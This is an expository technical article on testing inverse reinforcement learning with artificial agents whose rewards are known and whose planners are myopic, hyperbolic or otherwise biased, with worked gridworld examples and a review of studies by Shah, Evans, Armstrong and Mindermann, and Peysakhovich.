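# Testing Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Artificial Agents with Known Rewards and Different Planners

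## How reward inference is tested on artificial agents

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward from a record of its behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a programmer writes down a reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for optimal behaviour. They thought a solution could be used to find out what a natural system is optimising and to teach a machine a skill by example. The second use matters because rewards for ordinary tasks are hard to write down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field and its counterpart in econometrics, mention cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where engineers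 inferred a reward for routes from 110 million trips.

An agent's behaviour depends on both its goals and how it plans to reach them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes the student plans well has to conclude that the student preferred to lose sleep over the deadline and then miss it. The observer could reach a more sensible conclusion by knowing that people underestimate how long their work takes.

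Every IRL algorithm needs an assumption about how the agent plans, and that assumption may be wrong. Experimenters can measure the resulting error only if they know the agent's true reward, so they build the agents themselves. They give an agent a reward and a planning method, use its behaviour as input to an IRL algorithm that assumes a different planning method, and compare the inferred reward with the true one.

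### A gridworld of five squares

These experiments use a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of sequential choice. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power *t*. The usual test environment is a gridworld, a board on which the agent moves from square to square.

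In a simple example, the board is five squares in a row, numbered 1 to 5, and the agent can move left or right. It gets a reward of 1 for entering square 1 and 3 for entering square 5, and entering either square ends the walk. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Moves always succeed here, but on the boards of Shah and colleagues every move has some chance of sending the agent at a right angle to the intended direction.

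A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected discounted reward, and value iteration is the textbook way to find it. The value *V*(*s*) of a state is the most that an agent can expect to earn from there, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

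Here *T* is the transition probability and *r* the reward. Value iteration starts with every value at zero and applies the right-hand side to all states, again and again, until the numbers stop changing. On the five-square board that takes three sweeps, plus a fourth to confirm it:

| Sweep | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 3 |
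| 3 | 2.43 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.43 | 2.7 | 3 |

The 3 on the right spreads leftward by one square per sweep, shrinking by a tenth each time. The procedure reaches the same values from any starting guess, as Rawat and Rust note, though slowly when γ is close to 1. Once the values settle, the agent can compare actions using *Q*(*s*,*a*), the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards. In square 2, left is worth 1 and right is worth 2.43, so the optimal policy is to pass up the near prize and go to the far one.

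### From reward to behaviour and back

A planner is a function that takes an environment and a reward and returns a policy. One planner runs value iteration and then picks the best action. Many others are possible, including ones that misjudge probabilities or ignore distant rewards. IRL assumes a planner and infers the reward that would have led it to produce the observed behaviour.

Two assumed planners dominate the literature. The optimal planner always takes the action with the highest *Q*. The Boltzmann-rational planner takes better actions more often:

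$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

The constant β sets how reliable the agent is. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches the optimal planner. In square 2, a Boltzmann-rational agent steps right 81% of the time with β = 1 and 99.9% of the time with β = 5. Errors under this model are random, and they become rarer the more reward they lose, whereas human errors are often systematic. If an agent makes the same mistake every time and loses a lot of reward by it, the Boltzmann formula can explain this only with a reward that makes the mistake seem worthwhile.

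Researchers define *Q* in this formula differently. Shah and colleagues define it as above, assuming that the agent will act perfectly from the next step on. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) also put the noise into value iteration, replacing the maximum with an average weighted towards better actions so that the values account for later mistakes. Rawat and Rust describe a similar split between early Bayesian IRL and the maximum-entropy methods that followed. An algorithm can therefore assume a slightly wrong planner even when its assumed planner and the demonstrator (the agent whose behaviour it observes) are both called Boltzmann-rational.

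What an observer can learn depends heavily on which planner is in play. Suppose the demonstrator is optimal and steps right from square 2. Then the right-hand prize must be worth at least 1.23 times the left-hand one, and no amount of repetition will say more than that. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator gives away the size of the gap, because the logarithm of the odds between two actions equals β times the difference in their *Q* values. If it steps right 81% of the time and β is 1, the difference is 1.43. (If β is unknown, doubling all the rewards and halving β gives exactly the same policy.)

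In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for demonstrators that are still learning their task. If the observer knows only that the demonstrator's average loss per step shrinks towards zero, the observer can identify the best action, but no method is guaranteed to recover the reward values. In the simplest case, a repeated choice with a single state, the observer can recover the rewards by counting how often the demonstrator takes each action, provided the demonstrator settles into Boltzmann-rational choice and the observer knows β and the total of the rewards.

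The inversion usually takes one of two forms. Maximum-likelihood IRL looks for the reward under which the observed actions were most probable. For a record of states and actions, it maximises the product of π(*a*|*s*) over all the steps, where π is the policy that the assumed planner returns for the candidate reward. The algorithm has to run the planner again for each candidate, which takes most of the computing time. Bayesian IRL, introduced in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), starts with a prior probability for each reward, multiplies it by the same product, and rescales the results to sum to one. This gives a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single best guess.

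Suppose the five-square board has either a reward of 1 on the left and 3 on the right, or the reverse. The observer initially considers both equally likely and assumes a Boltzmann-rational planner with β = 1. The demonstrator then steps right from square 2. This step has probability 0.81 if the larger reward is on the right, and still has probability 0.36 if it is on the left, because a wrong step delays the agent only briefly before it turns round. The posterior probability that the larger reward is on the right is therefore 0.81/(0.81 + 0.36), or 69%. It rises to 93% if the demonstrator continues to square 5 without turning back. An observer who assumed an optimal planner would have been certain after the first step.

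### Why the demonstrators are not people

Most of this research aims to learn human preferences, but Chan and colleagues explain why experiments on human subjects are a poor way to test reward inference. An experimenter cannot assign a bias to a person. People have a mixture of biases, some of which psychologists have yet to discover, so an experimenter cannot vary one while holding the rest fixed. The experimenter also cannot look up a person's true reward. Subjects could write down what they want and then act on it, but their biases may affect the written report as well as the actions. An experimenter who misunderstood those biases would also misjudge what the subjects wanted, and could not detect the error from the data.

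With an artificial agent, the experimenter sets the true reward and can change the agent's bias by editing its code. Artificial agents can also supply many demonstrations. Shah and colleagues used 8,000 demonstrated policies in each experiment, far more than they could easily have collected from people. They rightly call the restriction to simple simulated problems a core limitation of their study. Such experiments can measure how much a given mismatch between the agent's planner and the one the algorithm assumes harms reward inference in a given environment, but they can't show how far real people are from the assumed planner.

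Researchers have tested inverse reinforcement learning on agents with known rewards since the field began. Ng and Russell used a 5-by-5 gridworld. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a public reimplementation by the programmer Shaz-5, describes an agent that crosses from the lower-left corner to the upper-right, with a 30% chance on each move of going in a random direction. The algorithm has to recover the reward from the agent's policy. In that test the demonstrator was optimal, and the algorithm assumed it was. The mismatch experiments keep the gridworld but use demonstrators that don't plan the way the algorithm assumes.

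### The protocol

Details vary, but the experiments follow the same steps.

1. The experimenter draws an environment and a true reward. Shah and colleagues scatter seven rewarded squares over random 14-by-14 boards. Chan and colleagues use random ten-state processes with 64 possible rewards.
2. The experimenter picks a planner for the demonstrator and runs it on the true reward. The result is a policy, and the algorithm will see either the whole policy or a sample of moves from it.
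3. The experimenter withholds the true reward. The algorithm still gets a description of the environment.
4. The algorithm infers a reward under its assumed planner.
5. The experimenter scores the inferred reward against the true one.

Shah and colleagues use percent reward, which is the total true reward earned by planning optimally for the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum possible. Chan and colleagues use log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the inference assigns to the true reward, so lower is better. On the five-square board, log loss is 0.69 for even odds, 0.37 for the posterior after one step right, and 0.08 for the posterior after the full walk. The two measures can disagree because some errors in the inferred reward never change the plan.

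A bad score alone does not show that the planner mismatch caused it, because inference also goes wrong when data are scarce or the algorithm is approximate. Chan and colleagues eliminate approximation error by computing the Bayesian posterior exactly. They also repeat the inference with the demonstrator's own planner as the assumed one, and the difference between the two runs shows how much the mismatch worsens inference. Shah and colleagues use the same approximate algorithm in every condition and change only the planner it has learned to imitate.

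Such a gap can also occur on the small board. If 3 is on the right again and the demonstrator looks only two moves ahead, it never considers square 5, which is three moves from square 2, and it steps left. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational planner with β = 1 then gives the true reward a probability of 23%, for a log loss of 1.46. That is worse than the 0.69 of an observer who ignores the evidence. An observer who assumes the correct planner also stays at 0.69, because a two-move planner steps left from square 2 under either reward, so the step gives no information about which reward is true.

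### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that an algorithm cannot infer both an agent's planner and its reward from behaviour alone. Their paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018. They assume that the observer has complete knowledge of the environment and of the agent's policy π. A planner *p* and a reward *R* are compatible with the evidence if *p*(*R*) = π. For any policy and any reward, a compatible planner exists. To prove this, let *p* be the planner that returns π no matter what reward it receives. Then *p*(*R*) = π for every *R*, so observing π does not rule out any reward.

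One may object that a planner which ignores its reward is hardly a planner. The next example is harder to dismiss. For any planner *p*, define its negation −*p* as the planner that does with *R* what *p* would do with −*R*. Negating both planner and reward then changes nothing:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

An agent that maximises a reward behaves exactly like an agent that minimises the negative of that reward. On the five-square board, the walk to square 5 fits an agent that seeks the larger of the prizes 1 and 3, but it fits equally well an agent that seeks the worst result when the ends are worth −1 and −3. A machine that inferred the negative reward and maximised it would pace between the middle squares for ever and collect nothing, which is the lowest score the true reward allows. Armstrong and Mindermann also borrow a bound from earlier work on corrupted rewards, which shows that whatever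 policy the machine follows, some reward it cannot exclude makes its loss at least half as bad as the worst possible.

Even when the planner is known, IRL has a milder ambiguity than the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states a theorem that expert behaviour determines the reward only up to a potential, a quantity attached to each state. Suppose the reward function adds 0.9 for every step into square 3 and subtracts 1 for every step out. The subtraction comes one step later, so it is worth 0.9 after discounting and cancels the addition, leaving every comparison between left and right unchanged. An error of this kind is harmless in the same environment but can mislead when the transition probabilities change. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching the agent in two sufficiently different environments removes this ambiguity up to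 a constant. More environments do not resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity, because an agent that minimises −*R* behaves like one that maximises *R* in all of them.

Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a planner and reward together, and argue that this does not help either. A few extra lines of code turn any compatible pair into an absurd one, such as a planner that always returns the policy π, paired with a reward of zero everywhere. Negating both the planner and the reward also takes only a few lines. They conjecture, based on qualitative arguments, that the sensible description of a human being is far more complicated than these absurd ones. This could be false, since the shortest program for a person's behaviour might include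 the sensible description. The conjecture looks weaker still for artificial demonstrators, because value iteration with seven rewarded squares is already a short program. Even then, the program with the true reward would be shorter than the one with its negative by little more than two minus signs, which is a weak basis for choosing between opposite rewards.

So every experiment has to add an assumption that cannot be inferred from the behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) conclude that in practice a method must either assume how rewards lead to behaviour or learn it from data, and most methods assume it.

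Shah and colleagues look for a weaker assumption than a fixed planner. They suppose that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments, and they keep the learned planner simple. This counts against a planner with a separate answer for every board, but it does not rule out one that minimises reward. They therefore add one of two assumptions. One is that the demonstrator is close to optimal, which a minimiser is not. The other is that the algorithm sees some tasks in which the reward is known, where it can check whether the demonstrator is collecting reward or avoiding it. If the demonstrator is a program, the experimenter wrote the rewards and already knows them, but a human demonstrator's rewards would have to be found out first.

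## Myopic and hyperbolic planners, with one worked inference

An observer who cannot infer both planner and reward from scratch can list a few plausible planners in advance, then infer the reward together with which of those planners fits the behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for agents that give in to temptation or act on false beliefs. One of its examples is a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit, whose smoking a model could predict well while still getting the person's values wrong.

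### Planners that weigh rewards by delay

With an ordinary discount factor γ, each step of waiting reduces a reward's value by the same proportion, so the ranking of two rewards never changes as they come nearer. Hyperbolic discounting, a prominent model of human impatience, divides a reward at delay *d* by 1 + *kd*, where *k* sets how steeply the agent discounts. The first steps of waiting therefore reduce the value by a far larger proportion than later ones. With *k* = 1 and delays in days, an agent offered 100 dollars now or 110 tomorrow values them at 100 and 55, so it takes the 100. If the same sums are 30 and 31 days away, it values them at 3.23 and 3.44 and prefers the 110, but on day 30 it switches to the 100.

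How such an agent plans depends on whether it foresees the change of mind. Evans and colleagues cover both cases by adding a delay *d* to the *Q* of the Boltzmann formula:

$$Q_d(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\bigl[Q_{d+1}(s',a')\bigr]$$

Here *s*′ is the next state, *a*′ is the action the agent expects to take there, and 𝔼 is the average over both. The delay *d* starts at zero and rises by one with each step the agent imagines. After each real step, the agent resets *d* to zero and plans again.

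The two planners differ only in how they predict *a*′:

- The naive planner predicts *a*′ by applying the Boltzmann formula to *Q* at delay *d* + 1. It assumes that its later self will weigh the options as it weighs them now, from a distance.
- The sophisticated planner predicts *a*′ by applying the formula to *Q* at delay 0. It knows that its later self will treat that moment as the present.

The sophisticated planner's predictions have to match what it will really do, and sometimes no fixed choice of actions achieves this. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that, when *k* = 1, some environments allow only sophisticated policies that randomise. (Chan and colleagues use the name "hyperbolic" for a different equation.)

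A myopic planner fits the same scheme. In its simplest form it counts every reward up to a delay of *C* steps in full and ignores the rest:

$$Q_d(s,a) = w(d)\,r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\bigl[Q_{d+1}(s',a')\bigr], \qquad w(d) = \begin{cases}1 & d \le C\\ 0 & d > C\end{cases}$$

*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2017), an online textbook that grew out of this work, adds the cutoff *C* to what an observer can infer. An infinite cutoff gives the ordinary planner. The textbook describes myopic planning as a general way to save time and memory, so an agent may be myopic simply because looking further ahead takes too much computation.

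### Two treats and a prize

A small example shows how much the choice of planner matters. An agent stands where three paths meet. The first leads to treat A in 3 steps. The second forks after 3 steps, with treat B 1 step down one branch and a prize 4 steps down the other, so B is 4 steps from the start and the prize is 7. The third reaches the prize in 8 steps without passing B. Each treat is worth 10 and the prize is worth 24. The walk ends when the agent reaches a treat or the prize, and the agent chooses without noise.

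The optimal agent here does not discount, but it receives a negligible penalty for each step, so it prefers the shorter of two routes. It walks past B and reaches the prize in 7 steps.

The naive agent has *k* = 1. At the start it values A at 10/4 = 2.5, B at 10/5 = 2 and the prize at 24/8 = 3, so it sets off for the prize by the second path. It plans to pass B at the junction because it values B at 2 and the prize at 3. When it reaches the junction, the delays have shrunk to 1 for B and 4 for the prize. It now values B at 10/2 = 5 and the prize at 24/5 = 4.8, so it goes to B instead. It could have had the same treat one step sooner at A.

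The sophisticated agent, also with *k* = 1, foresees that on the second path it will value B at 5 and the alternative at 4.8, and so will choose B. From the start, B is worth only 2, A is worth 2.5, and the detour is worth 24/9 = 2.67, so the agent takes the detour. Without the detour, it would choose A.

A myopic agent that sees 4 steps ahead knows of both treats but never considers the prize. It goes to A, the nearer one.

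### What each path reveals

Suppose an observer sees one of these paths, knows the layout, and assumes that the agent plans optimally. The observer would correctly infer from the optimal agent's path that the prize is worth more than a treat, but would wrongly infer from the myopic agent's path that the prize is worth no more than A, because an optimal agent would stop at A only if that were true. A machine that planned for the wrongly inferred reward would fetch a treat and collect 10 of a possible 24, a percent reward of 42%.

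If the observer lets the two treats differ in value, the naive agent's walk suggests that B is worth more than either A or the prize. If the observer knows that the treats are identical, no reward function explains the walk unless the treats and the prize are all worthless. Passing up A makes sense only if the prize is worth more than a treat, but then the agent should not stop at B.

A Boltzmann-rational observer can attribute the contradiction to chance, but with β = 1 and the true rewards, an otherwise optimal agent would turn aside at the junction only about once in 1.2 million visits. If the prize and treat were worth the same, it would do so half the time. The observer will therefore infer values that are much closer to equal than the true ratio of 2.4.

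The sophisticated agent misleads the observer least. It reaches the prize, and the observer correctly infers that it prefers the prize to a treat. Only the extra step is unexplained. An observer who allows each square its own small reward may conclude that the agent finds the squares on the detour rewarding, while one who allows for noise can dismiss the step as a mistake that barely reduced the agent's total reward.

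An observer who assumes the correct planner does much better. Let *t* be the value of a treat and *p* the value of the prize, and suppose the observer knows the agent is naive with *k* = 1. The agent preferred the prize to A at the start, so *p*/8 ≥ *t*/4 and the prize is worth at least 2 treats. At the junction it preferred B, so *t*/2 ≥ *p*/5 and the prize is worth at most 2.5 treats. The observer gets both bounds from a single walk.

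The detour is even more informative if the observer knows that the agent is sophisticated. The agent chooses the detour over A only if *p*/9 ≥ *t*/4, so the ratio *p*/*t* must be at least 2.25. The ratio also can't be above 2.5, because the agent would then have predicted that it would walk past B and would not have taken the detour.

| Demonstrator | Path | Inference under optimal planning | Inference under its own planner |
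|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Straight to prize | Prize worth more than a treat | The same |
| Naive, *k* = 1 | Past A's turning, then to B | B worth at least as much as the prize, and more than A | Prize worth 2 to 2.5 treats |
| Sophisticated, *k* = 1 | Detour to prize | Prize worth more than a treat, extra step unexplained | Prize worth 2.25 to 2.5 treats |
| Myopic, 4 steps | To A | A worth at least as much as the prize | Nothing about the prize |

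Much of this precision comes from knowing *k*. If the observer knows only that the agent is naive, the choice at the start implies *p*/*t* ≥ (1 + 7*k*)/(1 + 3*k*), and the choice at the junction implies *p*/*t* ≤ (1 + 4*k*)/(1 + *k*). Both can hold only if *k* is at least 0.2. Over those values of *k*, the prize could be worth anything from 1.5 treats to nearly 4. The observer can still infer that the prize is worth more than the treat, but the range is five times as wide as when *k* is known.

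The inference also depends on which hyperbolic planner the observer assumes. A naive agent never takes the detour, because the direct route always looks better from the start. A sophisticated agent never walks to B, because it would foresee the result and go to A instead. In this layout the path identifies the planner, but only because the list of candidates was so short. Armstrong and Mindermann's reward-minimising agent, for example, would fit any of these walks equally well.

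### Inferring beliefs, planner and reward together

Evans and colleagues ran a larger version of this inference in a gridworld of restaurants, with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be pleasant at first and disappointing afterwards. In one constructed episode, Alice takes the shortest route towards the café, passes a donut store and ends up inside it, although the other branch was closer to her starting point. In another, Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the donut store. A naive planner would act as Alice does, and a sophisticated planner would act as Beth does.

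An agent may have false beliefs about the world as well as being subject to temptation. Each agent starts with a probability for every possible state, such as the noodle shop being open or closed, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation. It then averages the expected reward of each action over the states it still thinks possible.

An agent in this model has five unknowns: its initial beliefs, its rewards, its type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), its *k* and its β. The observer starts with a uniform prior over a bounded range of each. Evans and colleagues divided the continuous ranges into a grid and computed the posterior exactly by enumeration, so their results do not depend on how well a search algorithm performed.

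If Alice knows which restaurants are open and the two donut stores are identical, the inference leaves two explanations for her walk. Either her choices are very noisy, or she is naive and values the café somewhat more than a donut. She would not have set out for the café if she valued it less, and she would have walked on to it if she valued it much more.

Beth's walk similarly implies a balance between the café's value and *k*. If she valued the café little, she would have gone straight for a donut, and if she valued it very highly, she could have passed the donut store without risk. But if the noodle shop is closed and she may not have known, she might instead have wanted noodles, found the shop shut and gone on to the café, in which case her route has nothing to do with temptation.

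The same ambiguity affects the naive agent in the treat example. An optimal agent that prefers treats to the prize and does not know about A would also walk to B. The observer can therefore infer opposite rankings of treat and prize from the same path, depending on whether they attribute it to the agent's planner or its beliefs. A Bayesian observer will often attribute it to the beliefs. If the values of treat and prize are uniform over the same range, half of all pairs fit the ignorant agent. Only 5% fit the naive agent with *k* = 1, because the prize must be worth between 2 and 2.5 times as much as the treat. The path therefore favors ignorance over temptation by ten to one, before the observer considers how common each failing is.

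Inference improves with more episodes. A third test used three episodes from one agent, which chose donuts twice and the café once, taking Beth's route to the café. The inferred probability that the agent preferred the café was 0.59 (95% interval ±0.05), and it rose when the prior made very noisy agents less likely. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the café visit only as noise. This is the paper's clearest case of planner mismatch reversing an inferred preference, although a probability of 0.59 indicates little confidence.

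### The comparison with human judges

Evans and colleagues constructed the episodes by hand, so they had no true reward to check these answers against and compared the answers with human judgement instead. They recruited the judges through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and took human inference as the gold standard for simple everyday situations, according to *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, a project summary for the Future of Life Institute (Kumar, 2016).

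In the first experiment, 120 people saw two episodes in which the agent went efficiently to the café, then saw one of the two walks. They rated four explanations of the walk from 1 to 3. For Alice's walk, the explanations were that the donut tempted her, that she wanted variety, that she preferred donuts, and that the café was too far. They rated temptation highest for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. But they had already seen evidence that the agent liked the café, and the experimenters supplied the explanations, which came from a pilot study.

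In the second experiment, the judges, 31 for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's, saw only one episode, did not know what the agent believed, and wrote their own explanations. Evans and colleagues sorted these into temptation, false belief, preference and other. For each walk, the three highest-scoring kinds of explanation were the same for the judges and the model, and false beliefs and plain preferences scored above temptation for both. Temptation scored lower in the model because even a time-inconsistent agent takes these routes only within a narrow range of rewards, which is also what counts against the naive agent in the treat example.

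In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes and judged which food the agent preferred. Evans and colleagues compared the café's 54% share of the answers with the model's probability of 0.59. This is weak evidence that the model matches human judgment, because the interval of 7 points either way includes an even split, and the share of people who choose the café is different from the probability each person assigns to it. If all 50 people had been 59% sure of the café and had named the likelier option, the share would have been 100%.

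The model's agreement with human judges shows that it explains behaviour somewhat as people do, but both could be making the same mistakes. Evans and colleagues called finding an alternative to the human standard a priority for later work. Agents with known rewards provide one, and Shah and colleagues later ran a larger gridworld test of this kind with the naive and sophisticated planners.

*Investigating Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Human Behavior* (Zatezalo, 2023), a smaller study done as a bachelor's thesis, applied maximum-entropy inference to time-biased agents on a 6-by-6 grid. The resulting paths matched an unbiased agent's by at most 42.6% for sophisticated agents and 39% for naive ones. However, the match peaked at only 44.7% for an agent with ordinary discounting, and Zatezalo concedes that the hyperbolic agents only approximate the originals, so the low scores are weak evidence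 about time inconsistency itself.

### Ten days of putting off work

In the treat example, the naive agent's error is limited because the layout fixes the delays, but procrastination removes that limit. Kumar describes a 2015 companion paper by the same group, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, which added greedy and myopic planners and a procrastination task. It showed that an observer who assumes optimal planning can make arbitrarily bad mistakes.

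In the textbook version by Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, an agent has ten days to do a job. Working costs *w* on the day and brings a reward *R* one day later, and each day of waiting has a small cost. The agent waits for nine days and works on the last. Two observers are given both costs and infer *R* and the noise level from the daily choices. The first assumes a noisily optimal agent. The second also allows for a naive hyperbolic discounter, so it infers the discount rate *k* as well.

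An optimal agent would work on the first day if *R* exceeded *w* and would otherwise never work. The first observer can explain the delay only by supposing that *R* barely exceeds *w* or that the agent acts almost at random.

Leaving aside the small waiting cost, a naive agent values working today at *R*/(1 + *k*) − *w* and working tomorrow at *R*/(1 + 2*k*) − *w*/(1 + *k*). It therefore prefers tomorrow whenever *R* is below (1 + 2*k*)*w*, and keeps putting the job off until the last day, when it works if *R* is at least (1 + *k*)*w*. An agent that delays until the last day and then works values the finished job at 2 to 3 times the effort if *k* = 1, and at 11 to 21 times if *k* = 10. The behaviour is identical in both cases, so an observer who assumes optimal planning draws the same conclusion about both. The true ratio of *R* to *w* has no upper limit as *k* grows.

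### An agent with two reward functions

Hyperbolic agents have one reward function but weigh it differently as time passes. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2018; presented at AIES 2019) instead explains temptation as a conflict between two reward functions. System 1, which is fast and habitual, gets a reward of 1 from a donut and 0 from a kale smoothie. System 2, which is deliberate, gets −1 from the donut and 1 from the smoothie.

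System 2 makes the choice, but overriding system 1 incurs a control cost equal to a constant ψ times the reward that system 1 loses. Kale is then worth 1 − ψ and the donut −1, so the agent eats kale only if ψ is at most 2. If it chooses a day in advance, both systems discount the outcome. System 1 discounts more steeply (γ₁ < γ₂), so the control cost shrinks faster than system 2's benefit from kale, and the limit on ψ rises to 2γ₂/γ₁. With the experiment's discount factors, γ₁ = 0.6 and γ₂ = 0.99, the limit is 3.3. An agent with ψ = 3 would eat a donut today and order kale for tomorrow.

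In the gridworld experiment ψ was 5, and the agent could walk to one donut or one smoothie. Peysakhovich built two versions, also called naive and sophisticated, but here the terms describe what system 1 expects. A naive system 1 expects to get what it wants from the next step on, so resisting the donut carries a large penalty anywhere near it, and the agent stays well away. A sophisticated system 1 knows that the agent will keep resisting, which lowers the penalty, so the agent passes just one step from the donut. Both agents eat the donut if they start close to it.

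The inference test gave the observer good data and the true discount factors, but not the agent's planner. Peysakhovich sampled 50 almost noiseless walks for each agent, starting from squares all over the board. The observer then applied maximum-likelihood IRL, assuming a rational, a naive or a sophisticated planner. Peysakhovich used a slower global search because local search kept ending at poor solutions, and averaged the results over 16 repetitions.

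When the observer assumed a rational planner, it inferred that both agents like donuts, because a rational agent that starts beside a donut and eats it must get a positive reward from it. An assistant that relied on this inference would offer a donut where system 2 would rather have nothing. When the observer assumed the matching two-system planner, it correctly found that only system 1 likes donuts.

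Whether the rational inference is wrong depends on which system's reward counts. Peysakhovich treats system 2's reward as the agent's true reward, and regards this clear standard as an advantage over hyperbolic models, in which an analyst must choose which moment's self to serve. But treating system 2's reward as the true one is still a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. An analyst who gave some weight to system 1's enjoyment would judge the offer of a donut less harshly.

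With mismatched two-system planners, the observer inferred the correct order of preferences when it assumed a sophisticated system 1 and the agent's was naive. In the reverse case, it made the same kind of mistake as with the rational planner, even though its model correctly included two systems and was wrong only about one system's expectations.

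## Gridworld tests of assumed and learned planners

So far, every observer has chosen the demonstrator's planner from a short list that a researcher wrote in advance. If the true planner is not on the list, the observer has to use a wrong one. Shah and colleagues (2019) asked whether a neural network could learn the planner from behaviour instead. They compared learned planners with the two planners usually assumed, optimal and Boltzmann-rational, on twelve kinds of artificial agent. Their results therefore also show how much a wrong assumption harms the observer's results, and for which agents.

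### Boards and demonstrators

Each task is a random 14-by-14 board on which at least half the squares are open and the rest are walls. Seven squares, all reachable from the agent's starting square, carry a positive or negative reward. On each turn the agent moves in one of four directions or stays where it is. Schwarzer and colleagues, who later reran this benchmark, report that the agent starts at the centre, transition noise is 0.2, each move carries a penalty of 0.01, and the discount factor is 0.95. An agent that stays on a good square keeps collecting its reward, so behaving well mostly means walking to the best square and staying there.

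The demonstrators use six planners. One is optimal, one is myopic, and two are the naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters of Evans and colleagues. The other two, overconfident and underconfident, misjudge how often their moves will succeed. All six are versions of value iteration, and each produces its own *Q* values. Each planner has a noiseless version, which takes the action with the highest *Q*, and a noisy version, which chooses actions using the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, so there are twelve demonstrators.

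The algorithm sees the demonstrator's whole policy on each of 8,000 boards. This is a lot of evidence, because the policy includes what the agent would do in squares it would never visit. For example, a myopic agent that starts far from the best square may never go there, but its policy still shows that it would walk to that square from nearby. Shah and colleagues averaged their results over 10 runs with different random seeds.

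### Overconfident and underconfident planners

An overconfident agent overestimates the probability of a move's most likely result, and an underconfident agent underestimates it. Shah and colleagues intended both as simple substitutes for human errors about probability. Psychologists have documented more specific errors, such as overestimating the probability of events that come easily to mind, but these have no obvious equivalent in a gridworld.

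Suppose a goal is worth 10 and the direct route to it runs beside a pit. Each step beside the pit carries a 10% chance of falling in, which costs 10 and ends the walk. A safe detour costs 3 in effort, so it is worth 7. The overconfident agent puts the chance of falling at 2% per step and the underconfident agent puts it at 20%. Ignoring discounting, they value the direct route as follows:

| Steps beside the pit | Overconfident estimate | True value | Underconfident estimate | Safe detour |
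|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 7 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 7 |

When the direct route has one step beside the pit, the optimal agent takes it and the underconfident agent takes the detour. When the direct route has three such steps, the optimal agent takes the detour and the overconfident agent still takes the direct route.

An observer who assumes optimal planning will attribute both mistakes to the pit's penalty. If the observer knows everything except that penalty, they will infer from the overconfident agent's walk that it is at most 1.1, and from the underconfident agent's detour that it is at least 20. A machine that planned for the first inferred reward would take the dangerous route and earn 65% of the achievable reward, while one that planned for the second would take the unnecessary detour and earn 88%. In both cases, the observer still knows where the goal is.

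### A network that performs value iteration

To learn a planner, Shah and colleagues needed a trainable function that could represent many planners. They used the value iteration network, a neural network introduced in *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016). A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training usually works by gradient descent, in which a program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats.

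The value iteration network treats the board as an image. One layer holds the reward of each square and another holds its current value. Each action has a filter, a small block of weights that slides over the board and computes a weighted sum of the rewards and values around each square. That sum is the action's *Q* value there, and the largest *Q* over all actions becomes the square's new value. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) writes one sweep in this form:

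$$Q^{(k)}_{s,a} = \sum_{\delta}\bigl(P^R_{a,\delta}\,R_{s+\delta} + P^V_{a,\delta}\,V^{(k-1)}_{s+\delta}\bigr), \qquad V^{(k)}_s = \max_a Q^{(k)}_{s,a}$$

Here *k* counts the sweeps, δ runs over the positions the filter covers, and *P*^R and *P*^V are the filter weights for rewards and values.

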